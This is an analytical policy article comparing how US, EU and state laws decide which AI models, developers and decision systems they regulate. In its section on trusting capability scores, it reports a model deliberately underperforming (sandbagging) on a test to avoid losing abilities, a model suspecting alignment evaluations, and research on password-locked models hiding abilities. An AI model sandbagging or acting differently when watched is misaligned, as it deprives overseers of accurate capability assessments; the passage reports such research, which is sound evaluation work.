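Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It released the model widely in July, after Axios reported that the administration had given a green light. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that opposes much of the administration's policy, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing. The argument is persuasive about the pressure on developers, because OpenAI could legally refuse but had just seen the government force a competitor's models offline. However, a licensing system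 normally has published conditions that an applicant can meet, and here there were none.

### After the August deadline

The White House said on 3 August that its AI framework was complete, but did not publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but the framework itself is not.

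Defense One later reported that the White House had told developers in August that it would exclude open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify, from the testing programme. The exclusion is odd if the purpose is to find dangerous hacking ability, because testing before release is most valuable for models that a developer cannot recall once people have copied them. On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that the agency wanted "access to all the models". He did not name any participating company or say whether the NSA had received an unreleased model.

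The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. That month the government released 132 pages of records to Protect Democracy, which had sued for them. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found that the records disclosed very little. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was still unclear in mid-October which models the framework covered.

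The administration has also sought pledges from individual companies, which are covered because they signed, regardless of how their models score on tests. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in September, which includes independent audits and internal controls. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik International, reported on 4 December that, according to the White House, companies had agreed to set minimum oversight standards by 31 January 2027.

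### A public rule and a secret one

The two governments both classify models by capability, but little else about their tests is alike.

| | EU: model with systemic risk | US: covered frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability that matters | General ability, compared with the most advanced models | Advanced cyber capability |
| Who classifies | The provider notifies; the Commission can designate | Director of the NSA |
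| Criteria | Public, though without benchmark scores | Classified |
| Consequence | Binding duties to evaluate the model, reduce risks, secure the model and report serious incidents | Optional government access for up to 30 days |
| Ways to contest it | Rebuttal on notification; reassessment of a designation after six months | The order creates no enforceable rights |
| Open-weight models | Can be covered | Excluded from the testing programme |

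The American test is more precise in one respect, because it concerns a particular kind of harm. But it would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen unless the model was also good at cyberattacks. The EU's broader standard can cover both dangers, but it provides no way to measure "match or exceed".

The two standards may also diverge over time. The EU's rises as the best models improve. Outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA's threshold is a fixed level of skill, but if it is, more models will pass it every year.

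A cyber benchmark may be kept secret because developers could train their models on published questions, which would make the scores meaningless, and because a detailed set of hacking tasks might help attackers. Neither reason explains why the White House withheld the unclassified framework, from which developers could learn who decides, how long the process takes and what happens after a disagreement. Other test results may also have become harder to obtain. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office refers to reports that officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main civilian body for testing models, to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

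### Capability levels in company frameworks

Developers also use capability tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. The EU includes this practice in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document from July 2025 that providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) explains that the Code lists capabilities (what a model can do) and propensities (what it tends to do) that providers have to evaluate.

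Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, each signatory must define "systemic risk tiers" for every risk it identifies. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, though the signatory may add other measures, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The signatory also explains in advance which safeguards it will use at each tier. Each company sets its own tiers, which help determine how it handles a model that the law already covers.

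Anthropic's treatment of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows how such a level works. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy then had a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model would reach this threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. The policy called for safeguards named ASL-3 for any model that crossed the threshold, including stronger protection against theft of the model and measures to block help with these weapons.

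In one trial, Anthropic asked participants to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. The system card for Claude Opus 4 reports that people with only ordinary internet access scored 25 per cent on average, while people who also had the model scored 63 per cent. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

A company can decide for itself how to treat a doubtful test result, but a law has to specify who bears the burden of the doubt. Above 10^25 FLOP, the EU places that burden on the provider, who must show that the model does not pose a systemic risk. Below that threshold, the Commission in practice has to make the case for designating the model. Under the American order, the NSA resolves the doubt, and nobody outside the government can review how it does so.

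### How far a score can be trusted

A capability score describes a model together with the tools, instructions and computing time that the evaluator gave it. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that the same model, GPT-4, solved 2.7 per cent of a set of software-repair tasks with an early set of supporting tools and 28.3 per cent with a better one. If a law had set its threshold at 20 per cent, it would have covered GPT-4 when tested with the better tools but not with the early ones.

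A model's score also depends on how much computing power it uses during the test. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's o3 on visual puzzles meant to measure reasoning. The model scored 75.7 per cent at one level of computing power and 87.5 per cent with about 172 times as much. A legal threshold based on scores would therefore need to specify the tools, the number of attempts and the computing power. Otherwise, a developer could stay below the threshold by limiting these during testing.

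Evaluators cannot anticipate every tool that customers will build later. Recital 111 of the AI Act notes that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market. The Code of Practice calls for signatories to test with at least the skill and resources that a realistic attacker would have. This standard is sensible, but evaluators have to guess what attackers will be able to do a year later.

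Some abilities have also had few tests. *Bench-2-CoP* compared nearly 195,000 questions from widely used benchmarks with the capabilities and propensities in the Code. None of the questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. The study looked at public benchmarks, and developers and government institutes also run their own specialised tests. Still, the finding is a reason not to fill the gap in Article 51 with benchmarks just because they are popular.

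A test result is also a poor guide to a model's behaviour elsewhere if the model behaves well because it suspects a test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Alignment evaluations examine how a model chooses to behave, for instance whether it breaks rules when it has the chance.

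A model that suspects it is being tested can still show what it can do, so its score on a capability test is misleading only if it deliberately does worse than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, produced this behaviour in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024). It gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test along with a document stating that a high score would lead to the removal of some of the model's abilities. The model's accuracy was 34 per cent, compared with 99 per cent when the document gave it a reason to do well.

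The arrangement was artificial, but it closely resembles a capability tier because a score above a known line would bring a consequence. The model scored below that line. The 96 per cent figure means that evaluators can no longer assume a model is unaware of the test and need some way to check for sandbagging, though it does not show that Mythos 5.2 sandbagged.

One way to test what a model can do is to train it briefly on the task. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good demonstrations often restored the ability without the password. The method is less certain to work on a model that resists the training, and it requires access that an outside evaluator may not have.

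### Why test at all

Most of the errors in capability tests, such as poor tools, too little time and sandbagging, make a model look weaker than it is. If a model breaks into a well-defended computer under fair conditions, the evaluator knows that it can. A regulator can therefore act on a high score with some confidence and treat a low one as provisional. Lawmakers might prefer to count computing operations because the number is stable, but neither a high count nor a low one shows whether a model can do any particular thing.

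High scores can also mislead if the model has seen the questions in training or the test is much easier than the real task. Evaluators can reduce both problems by using new questions and more realistic tasks.

Anthropic learned of Mythos's hacking ability by examining the model. An estimate of training compute made beforehand might have suggested that the model would be strong in general, but no one could have known from it that software maintainers needed to be called in.

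Tests can also settle disputes that measuring compute cannot. Anthropic objected that other public models could find the same flaws as Fable 5, a claim that anyone with access to those models and the disputed examples could check. A regulator with a published procedure could have run that comparison before ordering a model offline.

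## Company revenue and spending as a second condition

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a safety law for the most advanced models, and none defines its coverage by test results. A developer is covered if it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and has many more obligations if it also earns more than $500 million a year. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, has the same compute threshold but would take into account the developer's spending on AI as well as its revenue.

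### Why lawmakers added the developer's size

As more models pass 10^26 operations, a law that relied on compute alone would reach smaller and smaller companies. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) calls this "scope creep". The California Legislature wrote in the opening findings of *SB 53* (2025) that it wanted to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also conceded that smaller companies' models might later pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state might then need another law.

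Lawmakers raised the threshold from $100 million in an earlier version of the bill to $500 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the increase among several concessions to the bill's opponents. The $500 million figure therefore reflects which companies lawmakers were willing to burden more than it reflects where danger begins.

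Revenue is also practical to use because companies already calculate it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that imperfect proxies such as compute, revenue and spending are often easier to administer than measures of capability, and more predictable for companies.

New York's original RAISE Act used the cost of the model instead, applying to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). California's vetoed SB 1047 had a similar rule. A later amendment to the RAISE Act adopted California's revenue test for the heavier duties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The change matters for a company funded by investors, because it can meet a cost condition with its first big model, perhaps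 years before it has $500 million in sales.

### The three state laws

The three laws use almost the same definitions. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. That total includes operations the developer later uses to fine-tune the model. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share its controlling owner. Revenue from any source counts toward the $500 million, not only revenue from AI.

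Under SB 53, every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model, giving facts such as the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state. Only large developers must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that explains how the company identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

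Revenue also determines which developers the state can fine for breaking these rules. A California Legislature analysis describes a civil penalty for large frontier developers of up to $1 million per violation. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also limits its penalties to large developers, with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A smaller developer above the compute threshold must still publish and report, but it does not face these penalties if it fails to.

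According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. Large developers must also file a statement of who owns them and help pay for the office that administers the law.

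Illinois has also enacted SB 315, which the state's House of Representatives passed by 110 votes to none and Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). It too takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law, formally titled the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), requires large developers to have a framework from the start of 2028 and then to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. Neither of the other two states requires such an audit.

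Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard because developers of advanced models will offer their models in those states as well as everywhere else.

### The FRONTIER Act's size tiers

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and sorts the developers above it into three tiers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office sets out the duties, which accumulate from one tier to the next.

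| Tier | Gross revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Report on each new model; report safety incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published framework, yearly compliance audit, registration |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a federally licensed verifier |

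A developer must meet both the revenue and the spending condition to enter a higher tier. The totals include affiliates, and the developer recalculates them on the first day of each month. Spread over three years, $50 million in revenue is about $17 million a year, and $1 billion in spending is about $333 million. The spending condition will therefore be harder to meet for most companies able to train a frontier model.

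The bill counts "AI-related development expenditures", which are amounts that a company pays or incurs for AI "development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation", however the company treats them in its accounts or tax returns. If a developer buys $900 million of training chips and spreads the cost evenly over five years in its accounts, it reports $180 million a year, but the full $900 million counts toward the threshold at once.

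The list does not include running a finished model for customers, so that cost apparently does not count. Many developers use the same chips for training and for serving customers, and the definition has no rule for dividing the cost between the two. The definition is also not limited to spending on frontier models, so a developer that has trained one would also have to count what it spends on other work, such as software for warehouse robots.

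The bill's strongest power applies to all frontier developers, regardless of the size tiers. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier developer's model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the developer had no revenue. A June discussion draft from the same sponsors would have excluded such a company. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), the draft counted a company as a frontier developer only if it had more than $50 million in revenue.

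### Three companies under four laws

Three invented companies show how the tests differ. Each has trained one model with 2×10^26 operations and offers it in all three states.

| Company | Revenue | AI development spending over 36 months | California, New York and Illinois | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research lab | $10 million last year; $15 million over 36 months | $4 billion | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |
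| AI start-up | $400 million last year; $700 million over 36 months | $3 billion | Frontier developer | Large |
| Retail group | $20 billion last year; $60 billion over 36 months | $800 million | Large | Frontier developer |

Changing the test from revenue to revenue plus spending reverses the results for the start-up and the retail group. The retail group would become large under the FRONTIER Act if it spent another $200 million, and very large if its spending reached $10 billion. The company with models L and S is outside all four laws because both models are below the compute threshold.

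Spending on AI is a better measure than revenue because it at least concerns the activity that lawmakers worry about. But the research lab spends the most of the three and still avoids the heavier duties everywhere, because it has sold almost nothing. A revenue floor makes sense as protection for companies that cannot afford an audit, but it also exempts this lab, which can raise $4 billion and could pay for one.

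### The argument for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would prefer a trigger that doesn't depend on the model. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. It sets no minimum revenue, so the research lab would qualify if it spent $2 billion of its $4 billion last year.

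Ball and Ramakrishnan begin with the weaknesses of the alternatives. A compute threshold can miss capable models. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, outdid many leading models at mathematics and coding, but almost certainly took less than 10^26 operations to train. If the trigger is dangerous abilities, a developer could avoid regulation by not looking for them. Rules on use can also burden a great many businesses. Ball and Ramakrishnan read a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, as possibly requiring a small firm to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm would choose who saw the advertisement.

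Companies change more slowly than AI models, so legislators can track which firms spend billions on AI more easily than they can track the technical features of those firms' latest models. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a failure of internal procedure can make a safe product dangerous overnight. For this reason, American law regulates many banks and insurers as companies. It regulates medicines product by product, because a manufacturer's actions rarely make a pill more dangerous after it has left the factory.

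Models that are not especially alarming alone can also be dangerous in combination. For example, a developer might have a capable agent that lacks information about making pathogens and a much weaker model that has it. A rule is likely to address this combination only if it covers the developer's activities as a whole. Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that auditors should examine the organisation as well as its products, because even a model that a company never releases can cause harm.

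A company-wide rule can also avoid the question of when an altered model counts as a new one. For example, a law could require the developer to regularly disclose any major new capabilities it has found in any of its models.

Most of these advantages, however, come from the duties a law imposes, and a law can impose the same duties without a spending trigger. SB 53 uses compute to decide who is a frontier developer, but its framework covers security, internal governance and internal use across the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and say that combining a compute trigger with company-wide duties could be a "sensible, intermediate step". A spending trigger matters most for a company that spends billions on many small models, each trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and runs them together. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording would cover that company, but the state laws and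 the FRONTIER Act would not.

### Companies and models that a size test misses

A small firm with a capable model is the hardest case for regulating by size. A developer could train a model like S, which matches L's scores, for far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may not be adequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They suggest a separate set of rules if only a few firms make such models, and heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure if many do. Strict limits on possessing powerful models might also become necessary, but would threaten personal liberty. They write that they do not have "any very good answer" for how to regulate the remaining risks. They also reply that the largest developers would still need rules of their own, which is true but does not address the risks from S.

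Open-weight models raise a related problem, which Ball and Ramakrishnan do not separately answer. The state laws treat publishing a model's parameters as deployment, so a frontier developer must provide a report when it does so. But someone who downloads the model and removes its safeguards with a little fine-tuning does not become a frontier developer, because California and New York require that the person has used, or intends to use, enough compute to reach the threshold. In Ball and Ramakrishnan's comparison, a model with public parameters is more like the pill than the bank account, since the developer can no longer monitor or withdraw the copies. Supervising the company can still improve its decision about publishing, but has little effect on what happens afterward.

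A developer might also try to split its spending among several companies so that each stays below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan respond persuasively that courts and regulators already have ways to treat connected companies as one, such as the common-control tests in banking law, and that evasion would be easy to spot among so few developers.

All four laws add affiliates' money together. The state definitions of an affiliate include direct and indirect control, but the FRONTIER Act mentions only control "through an intermediary", so a parent that owns a lab directly could argue that it is not an affiliate. A court might well reject that reading, but Congress could remove the doubt by using the states' wording in the bill. None of the definitions covers an investor that supplies billions without gaining control, so that investor's revenue does not count.

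These laws do not cover companies that only deploy AI, whatever their size. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a business does not become a frontier developer by using, hosting or building on another company's model. A bank with $50 billion in revenue could therefore give an AI agent control of its payment systems and have no obligations under the RAISE Act.

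Ball and Ramakrishnan do not claim that regulating developers should replace every rule on use. They argue that customers can seldom detect what a model learned in training, which is a good reason to regulate developers first when the flaw is hidden in the model. That reason is much weaker when a customer such as a bank decides to let an agent move money without approval, because the bank knows what it has permitted and the developer may not.

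## Rules based on a system's purpose or its part in a decision

An employer that uses someone else's AI to choose whom to interview has no duties under the laws triggered by compute, test results or company size. Rules on automated decisions, which are much older, can apply to that employer. France restricted decisions based solely on an automated profile in 1978, and the EU adopted a similar rule in 1995. Their modern successors are action tiers, which cover a system because of the task it performs or its part in a decision, whatever its model's abilities.

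### How a system becomes high-risk in the EU

Article 6 of the AI Act has one test for regulated products and another for sensitive uses. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and an outside body must assess the product before sale. Software that guides a surgical robot is an example. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to narrow what counts as a safety component. AI now counts only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. AI that only makes a machine more convenient or efficient does not count, even inside a regulated product.

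Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its intended purpose is one of the uses listed in Annex III. The list has eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the listed uses within each area count, though the Commission can add others. The listed employment uses include placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates.

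The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, explain how the Commission would apply these tests. The guidelines will not be binding even when final.

Two examples in the draft show how a system's classification can depend on whom it serves. Software that matches CVs to vacancies is high-risk if an employment agency uses it to rank candidates, but software that ranks vacancies for a jobseeker, and shows the results to nobody else, is outside Annex III. The two programs may do nearly the same calculation, but only the agency's can keep a person from being considered for a job.

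Before putting a high-risk system on the market, the provider must manage the system's risks, control the quality of its data, keep logs, design it for human oversight and register it in an EU database.

### Exceptions for minor tasks

Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed purpose can be exempt from the high-risk category only if its provider shows that at least one of four conditions applies. The European Commission gives examples from recruitment for most of these conditions.

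| Condition in Article 6(3) | Example |
|---|---|
| (a) Narrow procedural task | Checking an applicant's bar membership against the official register; scheduling interviews |
| (b) Improving the result of a finished human activity | Flagging errors in a report that a person has completed |
| (c) Detecting patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result | Auditing anonymised hiring records for bias |
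| (d) Preparing for an assessment | Converting the file formats of CVs; sorting degrees into standard categories |

In all these examples, the system does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. Classification under Article 6 therefore starts from the provider's purpose but also depends on the system's part in the decision. A tool that sorts school applications by the grade applied for qualifies for the exception. It would not qualify if it also marked some applications as more useful than others, because that is a judgement about their merits.

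Providers assess their own systems. Meeting one condition is enough to qualify for an exception, and no one separately assesses the remaining risk. A provider that relies on an exception must write down its reasons and register the system. National authorities can check those reasons and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. The Commission wants authorities to read the conditions narrowly, which makes sense when the company applying them has a financial interest in qualifying.

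None of the exceptions applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, health or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it may involve no judgement or prediction about them. The Commission gives the example of a system that looks for departures from a company's past hiring decisions, which loses its exception if it evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics in doing so.

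### The postponed dates

The rules for high-risk systems under Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products a year later. The Digital Omnibus (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744) moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030.

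Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, the law presumes that its system meets the matching requirement. Without one, the provider has to work out for itself how accurate a hiring tool must be, or how to test it for bias, and an authority may disagree. According to the European Parliament's research service, the Commission requested the standards from two European standards bodies in May 2023. The bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and a second one in August 2025. By late October 2026 only one standard was out, on quality management in companies that provide AI systems.

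The European Parliament and Council also blamed national governments' delays in setting up authorities and procedures for assessing products. The Commission's guidelines were late too. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that they were due on 2 February. The remaining standards may still not be ready by the new dates, so a hiring tool's provider may have to comply in December 2027 without them.

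### Decisions made solely by machine

European job applicants already have some protection under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right applies whether the system making the decision uses a simple formula or a large language model.

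A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can contest the result, give their own view and demand that a human intervene. In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications might need to remove unsuitable ones automatically, though an employer with 40 could hardly make the same argument.

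Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but an employer cannot avoid it by having an employee approve every result without thought. Under the same guidelines, the reviewer must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. By the same reasoning, a ranking of applicants could count as the decision if the employer nearly always follows it.

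### Colorado's consequential decisions

Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI never took effect. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that will apply from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers automated decision-making technology that a business uses to "materially influence" a consequential decision. A decision is consequential if it concerns a person's access to, selection for or pay in education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. The law excludes advertising, so it does not cover a system that chooses who sees a job advertisement, though such a system can be high-risk in the EU.

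An output materially influences a decision if it is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome. The statute lists ranking, scoring and recommending among the ways an output can do this. Clerical uses do not count, nor do tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to review.

An employer that uses covered technology must tell applicants beforehand. If it rejects someone, it has 30 days to describe in plain language what part the technology played. The applicant can then correct inaccurate data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". Developers must give employers documentation on the technology's intended uses, known limitations and training data. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, a business generally has 60 days to correct a violation if the attorney general thinks it can be corrected.

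The 2024 law also required companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination, a duty that the new law drops (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). Existing laws against discrimination still apply, and courts will divide fault between the developer and the employer. But an applicant now has to discover the discrimination and act on it. The required notices help, but each describes only one decision, so a pattern across thousands of applicants is hard to see.

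### California's privacy regulations

The California Privacy Protection Agency wrote its rules on automated decision-making technology under the state's consumer privacy law. They took effect in January 2026, and businesses already using such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Significant decisions are those that provide or deny lending, housing, education, work or health care.

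The agency covers a technology only if it replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved only if they:

- know how to interpret the output and use it in the decision;
- review and analyse the output along with any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision.

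An earlier draft would have covered many more systems because it included technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, such as a score that a recruiter uses as a primary factor. The agency removed that wording in 2025, so an employer can now rely heavily on a score without being covered, as long as its recruiters meet all three conditions.

A covered business must give notice before using the technology, explain on request how it reached a decision, and generally let people opt out. Employers can refuse an opt-out in hiring if they use the technology only to assess whether applicants can do the job, and it works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. They can also refuse if they offer an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

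### The ranking tool and its human reviewer

Two employers bought the hypothetical company's hiring tool. At one, a recruiter reads every application and treats the ranking as a suggestion. The other interviews the ten top-ranked applicants and doesn't read the other applications.

| Rule | Effect of human involvement | Recruiter reads every application | Recruiter reads only the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
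| EU AI Act, Annex III | None on whether the purpose is listed | High-risk | High-risk |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Real human judgement takes the decision outside the rule | Probably outside | Covered for the applicants left unread |
| Colorado | The rule still applies if the output affects the outcome | Probably covered | Covered |
| California | A reviewer who meets the three conditions takes the technology outside the rule | Outside | Covered for the applicants left unread |

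None of the AI Act's exceptions apply to the tool, because it profiles people by evaluating their suitability for a job. The European Commission writes that a provider cannot escape the high-risk category just by requiring a human to be involved. Under the Act, providers of high-risk systems must make human oversight possible. In Colorado, a rejected applicant can request human review afterwards. California's rule, by contrast, does not apply if humans are sufficiently involved in the decision, and Article 22 of the GDPR works in much the same way.

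A rule of this kind encourages employers to keep people in the process, which is useful if those people look at the applications. But it also gives employers a reason to make the review look more thorough than it is. Spending five minutes on each of 500 applications takes a recruiter almost 42 hours, and an employer that bought the tool to avoid that work will be tempted to have someone glance at the list and approve it. A review like that would not meet California's three conditions, but to show this an investigator would have to establish how carefully a recruiter read documents months earlier. Colorado's test is easier for an investigator to apply, since it's possible to compare the ranking with the list of people interviewed.

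The AI Act avoids this problem by classifying the tool the same way however each employer uses it. The drawback is that the provider has the same duties even if all its customers read every application carefully. That seems reasonable for software sold to rank people, because the provider cannot know which customers will be careful.

### A general assistant with the same task

Now suppose a recruiter uses the company's writing assistant instead of buying the hiring tool. The assistant runs on the same model, and the recruiter gives it 200 CVs and a job description and asks for the ten best candidates. The list may be identical to the one the hiring tool would have produced, and the effect on an applicant who is left off it is the same.

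Little changes for the employer under the rules based on decisions. If it interviews only those ten people, Article 22 and the Californian regulations apply to the other 190 as before. Colorado's law is less clear because it excludes technology that answers questions or makes recommendations in ordinary language, provided that nobody has marketed, configured or intended it for use in a consequential decision and that its acceptable-use policy prohibits such use. The statute refers to intention "by a person", whose ordinary meaning includes a recruiter. On that reading, the exclusion no longer applies once the recruiter asks for a ranking, and the employer must give the applicants the notices the law requires.

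Colorado, however, requires documentation from the assistant's developer only if the assistant was marketed, configured or licensed for such decisions. An employer that misuses a writing assistant may therefore have to explain a rejection without the information that the developer of a hiring tool would have supplied. The law limits some of the employer's disclosures to what the developer has provided, so the applicant gets less of an explanation.

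Under the AI Act, the result depends on the assistant's intended purpose, which is determined by what its provider has written about it. Before general-purpose systems, the purpose was usually easy to establish, because software built to rank applicants came with a manual describing that use. But a writing assistant can rank applicants even if no one planned for it to do so.

Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines covers such systems. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, authorities will treat those uses as part of its intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's other material promotes it. For example, if the invented company's terms forbid using the assistant for recruitment,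 but its website shows a manager using it to compare CVs, the assistant is high-risk.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the paragraph as creating a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and warns that it may set a demanding standard. It points out that many providers openly advertise their products for recruitment, legal research or decisions in public bodies. A provider that advertises a use and disclaims it in the small print has little reason to complain. The harder case is a provider that never mentions recruitment.

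The draft treats that provider's silence about a use as intent, and it is doubtful whether the Act allows this. The Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside the intended purpose that a provider ought to expect. If foreseeable uses count as intended, that term covers little. The draft's reference to a system's "functionalities and capabilities" also brings a capability test into a category that was supposed to depend on purpose. A more capable assistant has more feasible uses, so its provider has to exclude more purposes. The Court of Justice may eventually have to decide whether the Commission's reading is right.

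Taken literally, paragraph 12 would make almost every general assistant high-risk, although the Commission had expected only a small share of AI applications to be high-risk. A provider would have to either meet the requirements for recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking and the other listed uses, each with its own sources of error, or exclude those uses throughout its material. Most providers would presumably exclude them, and would lose little by doing so if customers went on ranking CVs with the assistant anyway.

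### When the customer becomes the provider

If the exclusions are clear and consistent, responsibility can pass to the customer. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. An employer that routinely uses the writing assistant to choose interviewees could therefore have to produce technical documentation and manage the risks of a model it did not train and cannot inspect.

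The wording of the assistant's sales material therefore determines which company has the heavier duties. If the provider markets the assistant for everything, the provider has those duties and the employer is only a deployer. If the provider excludes recruitment in all its material, the employer may become the provider by using the assistant for recruitment. The applicants are in the same position either way, but in the second case the company responsible for the system knows much less about how it works.

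It is also unclear what counts as changing a system's purpose. An employer that writes standing instructions for ranking CVs and connects the assistant to its recruitment database has plainly given the system a new purpose, but a recruiter who types a single request to rank CVs may not have, even though that use is prohibited. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle the point.

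### Agents that choose their own steps

The recruiter who asks for a ranking at least knows that the system is ranking people. A recruiter might instead ask an agent to fill a vacancy by Friday. The agent might write the advertisement, search a database for candidates, discard some applications and arrange interviews. Arranging interviews would qualify for an exception on its own, but discarding applications would not. Neither the provider nor the recruiter specified that step; the agent selected it while working, long after the provider had classified the system.

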